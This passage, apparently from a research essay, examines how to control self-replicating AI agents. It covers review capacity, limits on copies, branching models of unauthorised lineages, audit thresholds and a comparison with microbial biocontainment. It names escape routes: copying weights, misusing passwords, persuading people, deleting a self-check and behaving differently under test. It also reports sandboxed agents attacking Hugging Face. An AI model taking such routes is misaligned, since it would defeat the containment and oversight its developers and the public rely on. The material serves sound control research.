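The evidence cited for this claim comes from OpenClaw. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and over 5,400 shared skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the skill registry. This fits the claim, but showing that rapid growth caused the vulnerabilities would require a comparable registry that grew more slowly.

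The claim becomes more plausible with the added assumption that safety depends on a limited amount of review:

```
share of products reviewed =
    (hours of review per day) /
    (products per day × hours needed per product)
```

A team with 100 hours of review per day can check 200 products a day if each takes half an hour. If the system produces 400 a day, the team can check only half of them. If it still produces 200, but they become so unfamiliar that each takes two hours, the team can check only a quarter. Either change reduces safety if the hours of review stay the same.

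The trade-off is weaker for work that is easy to check, such as mathematical proofs written in Lean, but most of what agents do is harder to check. Sheth and colleagues have identified a real problem for many current agents, but they assume it applies to every open-ended system.

### Control over reproduction

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. Their most demanding recommendation is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". According to the blog post *Evolving AI* (2026), the plan is for developers to run evolving systems in isolation and release the products only after testing them. The post raises the question of whether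 a deceptive system could pass those tests.

Containing a system need not reduce novelty much, because the system can keep evolving inside the barrier, as programs did in Tierra's virtual machine. Having a person approve every copy would be a greater burden. At one minute each, approving 10,000 agents would take about 167 hours, nearly twice as long as OpenAI's agents needed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A limit on the total number of copies would be more practical.

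Absolute control is no longer possible once people have downloaded a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests or close an account, but someone with a downloaded model can copy it, change it and run it offline. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) points out that agents released as downloadable models could spread beyond the reach of the original developer's safeguards, so the owners of computers and networks would have to limit the agents' chances to replicate.

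Such control would be imperfect, so the natural goal is to make each unauthorised agent leave fewer than one successor on average. Cadotte proves that this may not be enough. Suppose each unauthorised agent leaves half a successor on average, and 1% of authorised agents produce an unauthorised copy in each generation:

```
unauthorised agents in next generation =
    0.5 × (unauthorised now) + 0.01 × (authorised now)
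```

If there are always 1,000 authorised agents, the number of unauthorised ones settles at 20. If the authorised population instead grows by 10% per generation, there are almost 2,000 unauthorised agents after 50 generations, and the number keeps growing. Every unauthorised lineage still dies out, but new ones appear faster.

Two lineages that shrink when alone can grow together if each helps the other reproduce. This kind of dependence evolved among Tierra's cooperating programs, which could reproduce only in groups. An auditor who tested one of them in isolation would have concluded that it was harmless.

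Switching between two rules can cause growth even when each rule is safe on its own. Suppose every agent runs for one day. Under the first rule, each agent on a company's servers may start two agents in the cloud, and cloud agents may start none. The second rule swaps the two locations. A population that starts on the servers dies out within two days under either rule alone, but it can double every day if the company alternates the rules, starting with the first. A company can rule out such growth by finding a way to weight agents by location so that the population's total weight falls under every permitted rule. No such weighting exists here, because a cloud agent would have to count for less than half as much as a server agent under the first rule and more than twice as much under the second.

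Cadotte also derives a limit on the total expected harm from a reproducing population. These are mathematical results about models, and applying the limit requires knowing how often agents escape and how much damage each escape does.

### Thresholds that an auditor could check

Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. An assessor would ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable the model is. They would permit release only if agents can't acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They also want signed variants that someone can revoke, a sandbox, independent logs of risky tool calls and shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

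These are yes-or-no conditions, and Rana and Singh give no numbers or data for setting them. A system can formally meet a condition and still fail. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they ran in sandboxes. A better threshold would state which attacks a sandbox had withstood, and for how long. Auditors could also measure how many working successors an agent leaves without approval, how much of its prompt and notes they inherit, and whether differences in the prompts and notes affect how many successors they leave in turn. Pilgrim and colleagues could trace all of this in their arithmetic market, because their software recorded every prompt and its descendants.

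Some conditions would limit novelty more than others. A ban on renting computers without permission would hardly affect an agent that designs algorithms. Requiring a new signature for every variant would slow a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves by rewriting itself, unless developers automated the signing. Automatic signing would still record which variants exist, but no person would have assessed them.

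Who could enforce these measures depends on where the model runs:

| Measure | Model on a company's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on copies | The company | Owners of the computers where copies would run |
| No unsupervised renting of computers | The company and cloud providers | Cloud providers, if they verify who is renting |
| Signed, revocable variants | The company | Only hosts that refuse to run unsigned agents |
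| Records of descent | The company, with outside audits | People who modify the model, or sites that require records for uploads |
| Shutdown tests | The company or an auditor | The developer before release, but nobody reliably after later changes |

A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry supports too, would have the same weakness. It could deter companies and give authorities grounds to act, but it would not physically stop someone willing to break it. This may soon matter in practice. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects self-replicating AI before long.

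### Microbes that depend on a synthetic nutrient

Biologists face a similar problem with engineered microbes, and they have measured how often their safeguards fail. In 2015, two papers in *Nature* described *E. coli* bacteria that could grow only when given a synthetic version of an amino acid, the type of molecule that makes up proteins. In one, Rovner and colleagues used a strain whose genome no longer contained the three-letter sequence TAG, which normally tells a cell to stop building a protein. They made TAG tell the cell to insert the synthetic amino acid instead, and placed it in essential genes. Without the synthetic amino acid, the cells could not complete proteins they needed to live. The other paper described essential proteins redesigned to require a synthetic amino acid.

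According to *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety*, fewer than about one in a million cells escaped in several of Rovner's strains with one altered protein. Combining alterations lowered the rate further. The best strain had three altered genes, and *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* reports no detectable escapes from it during a week on solid medium or 20 days in liquid.

Three alterations are a much better barrier than one only if no single mutation can defeat them all. A mutation in one of the cell's tRNAs, the molecules that match genetic sequences to amino acids, could make the cell read every TAG as an ordinary amino acid. The best strain therefore also lacked particular tRNA genes, as *Genetic Code Expansion* notes. The escape calculation for AI agents also depends on the barriers being independent.

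Researchers measure an escape rate by growing cells with the nutrient, spreading a known number on plates without it and counting the colonies that appear. Five colonies from five million living cells would mean a rate of one in a million. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* (2026) used this method on 18 strains with a different kind of chemical dependence and found rates from 1.8 to 29 per million. Most of these were at the experiment's detection limit, so the true rates may be lower.

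Escape rates vary widely among other designs. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* (2015) estimated one escape per 71,000 cell divisions, while *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* (2020) found fewer than 3.67 per 10 billion cells over 15 days in another species, *Bacillus subtilis*. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* gives the US National Institutes of Health guideline as fewer than one escape per 100 million cells. Under that limit, a tank holding a trillion cells could still contain up to 10,000 escapees.

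A low escape rate on a plate also doesn't guarantee containment elsewhere. *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* (2015) warns that neighbouring organisms or the environment can supply a missing nutrient. A major advantage of synthetic nutrients is that this is less likely, because they don't occur in nature.

### Why AI agents have no comparable rate

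The bacterial measurement works because escape is clearly defined and a researcher can run billions of nearly identical trials on a few plates. The cells don't learn from each other's failures or behave differently because they are being tested. An escapee on a plate is also easy to destroy.

Agents satisfy few of these conditions. An agent might escape by copying its weights, misusing a password or persuading a person to help, and each route would need its own test. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent escapes less than once in 100 million runs would take about 300 million independent runs without an escape. At a dollar per run, that would cost $300 million, and any update to the agent could make the result out of date. Running every OpenART scenario once on all 75 combinations would give fewer than 800,000 trials, and a single rate would be hard to interpret because the agents and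 scenarios differ.

Developers can still measure narrower things, such as how often an agent gets past a particular barrier under stated conditions. OpenAI did something similar when it repeated its July test with different instructions and software. But the result applies only to those conditions, and an agent that recognises the test may act differently outside it.

The bacteria also suggest making agents depend on something they can't make or find for themselves. A short-lived password that an agent must keep renewing would be a weak barrier, because an agent able to edit its own code could delete the line that checks it. The bacteria can't drop their dependence so easily, because it is built into proteins they need to survive. The closest equivalent is an agent that runs on a model whose weights stay on a company's servers. If the company cuts it off, the agent still has its notes and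 tools but no model to use them. It could get around this by switching to a downloaded model, much as a bacterium can survive on a nutrient from its neighbours.
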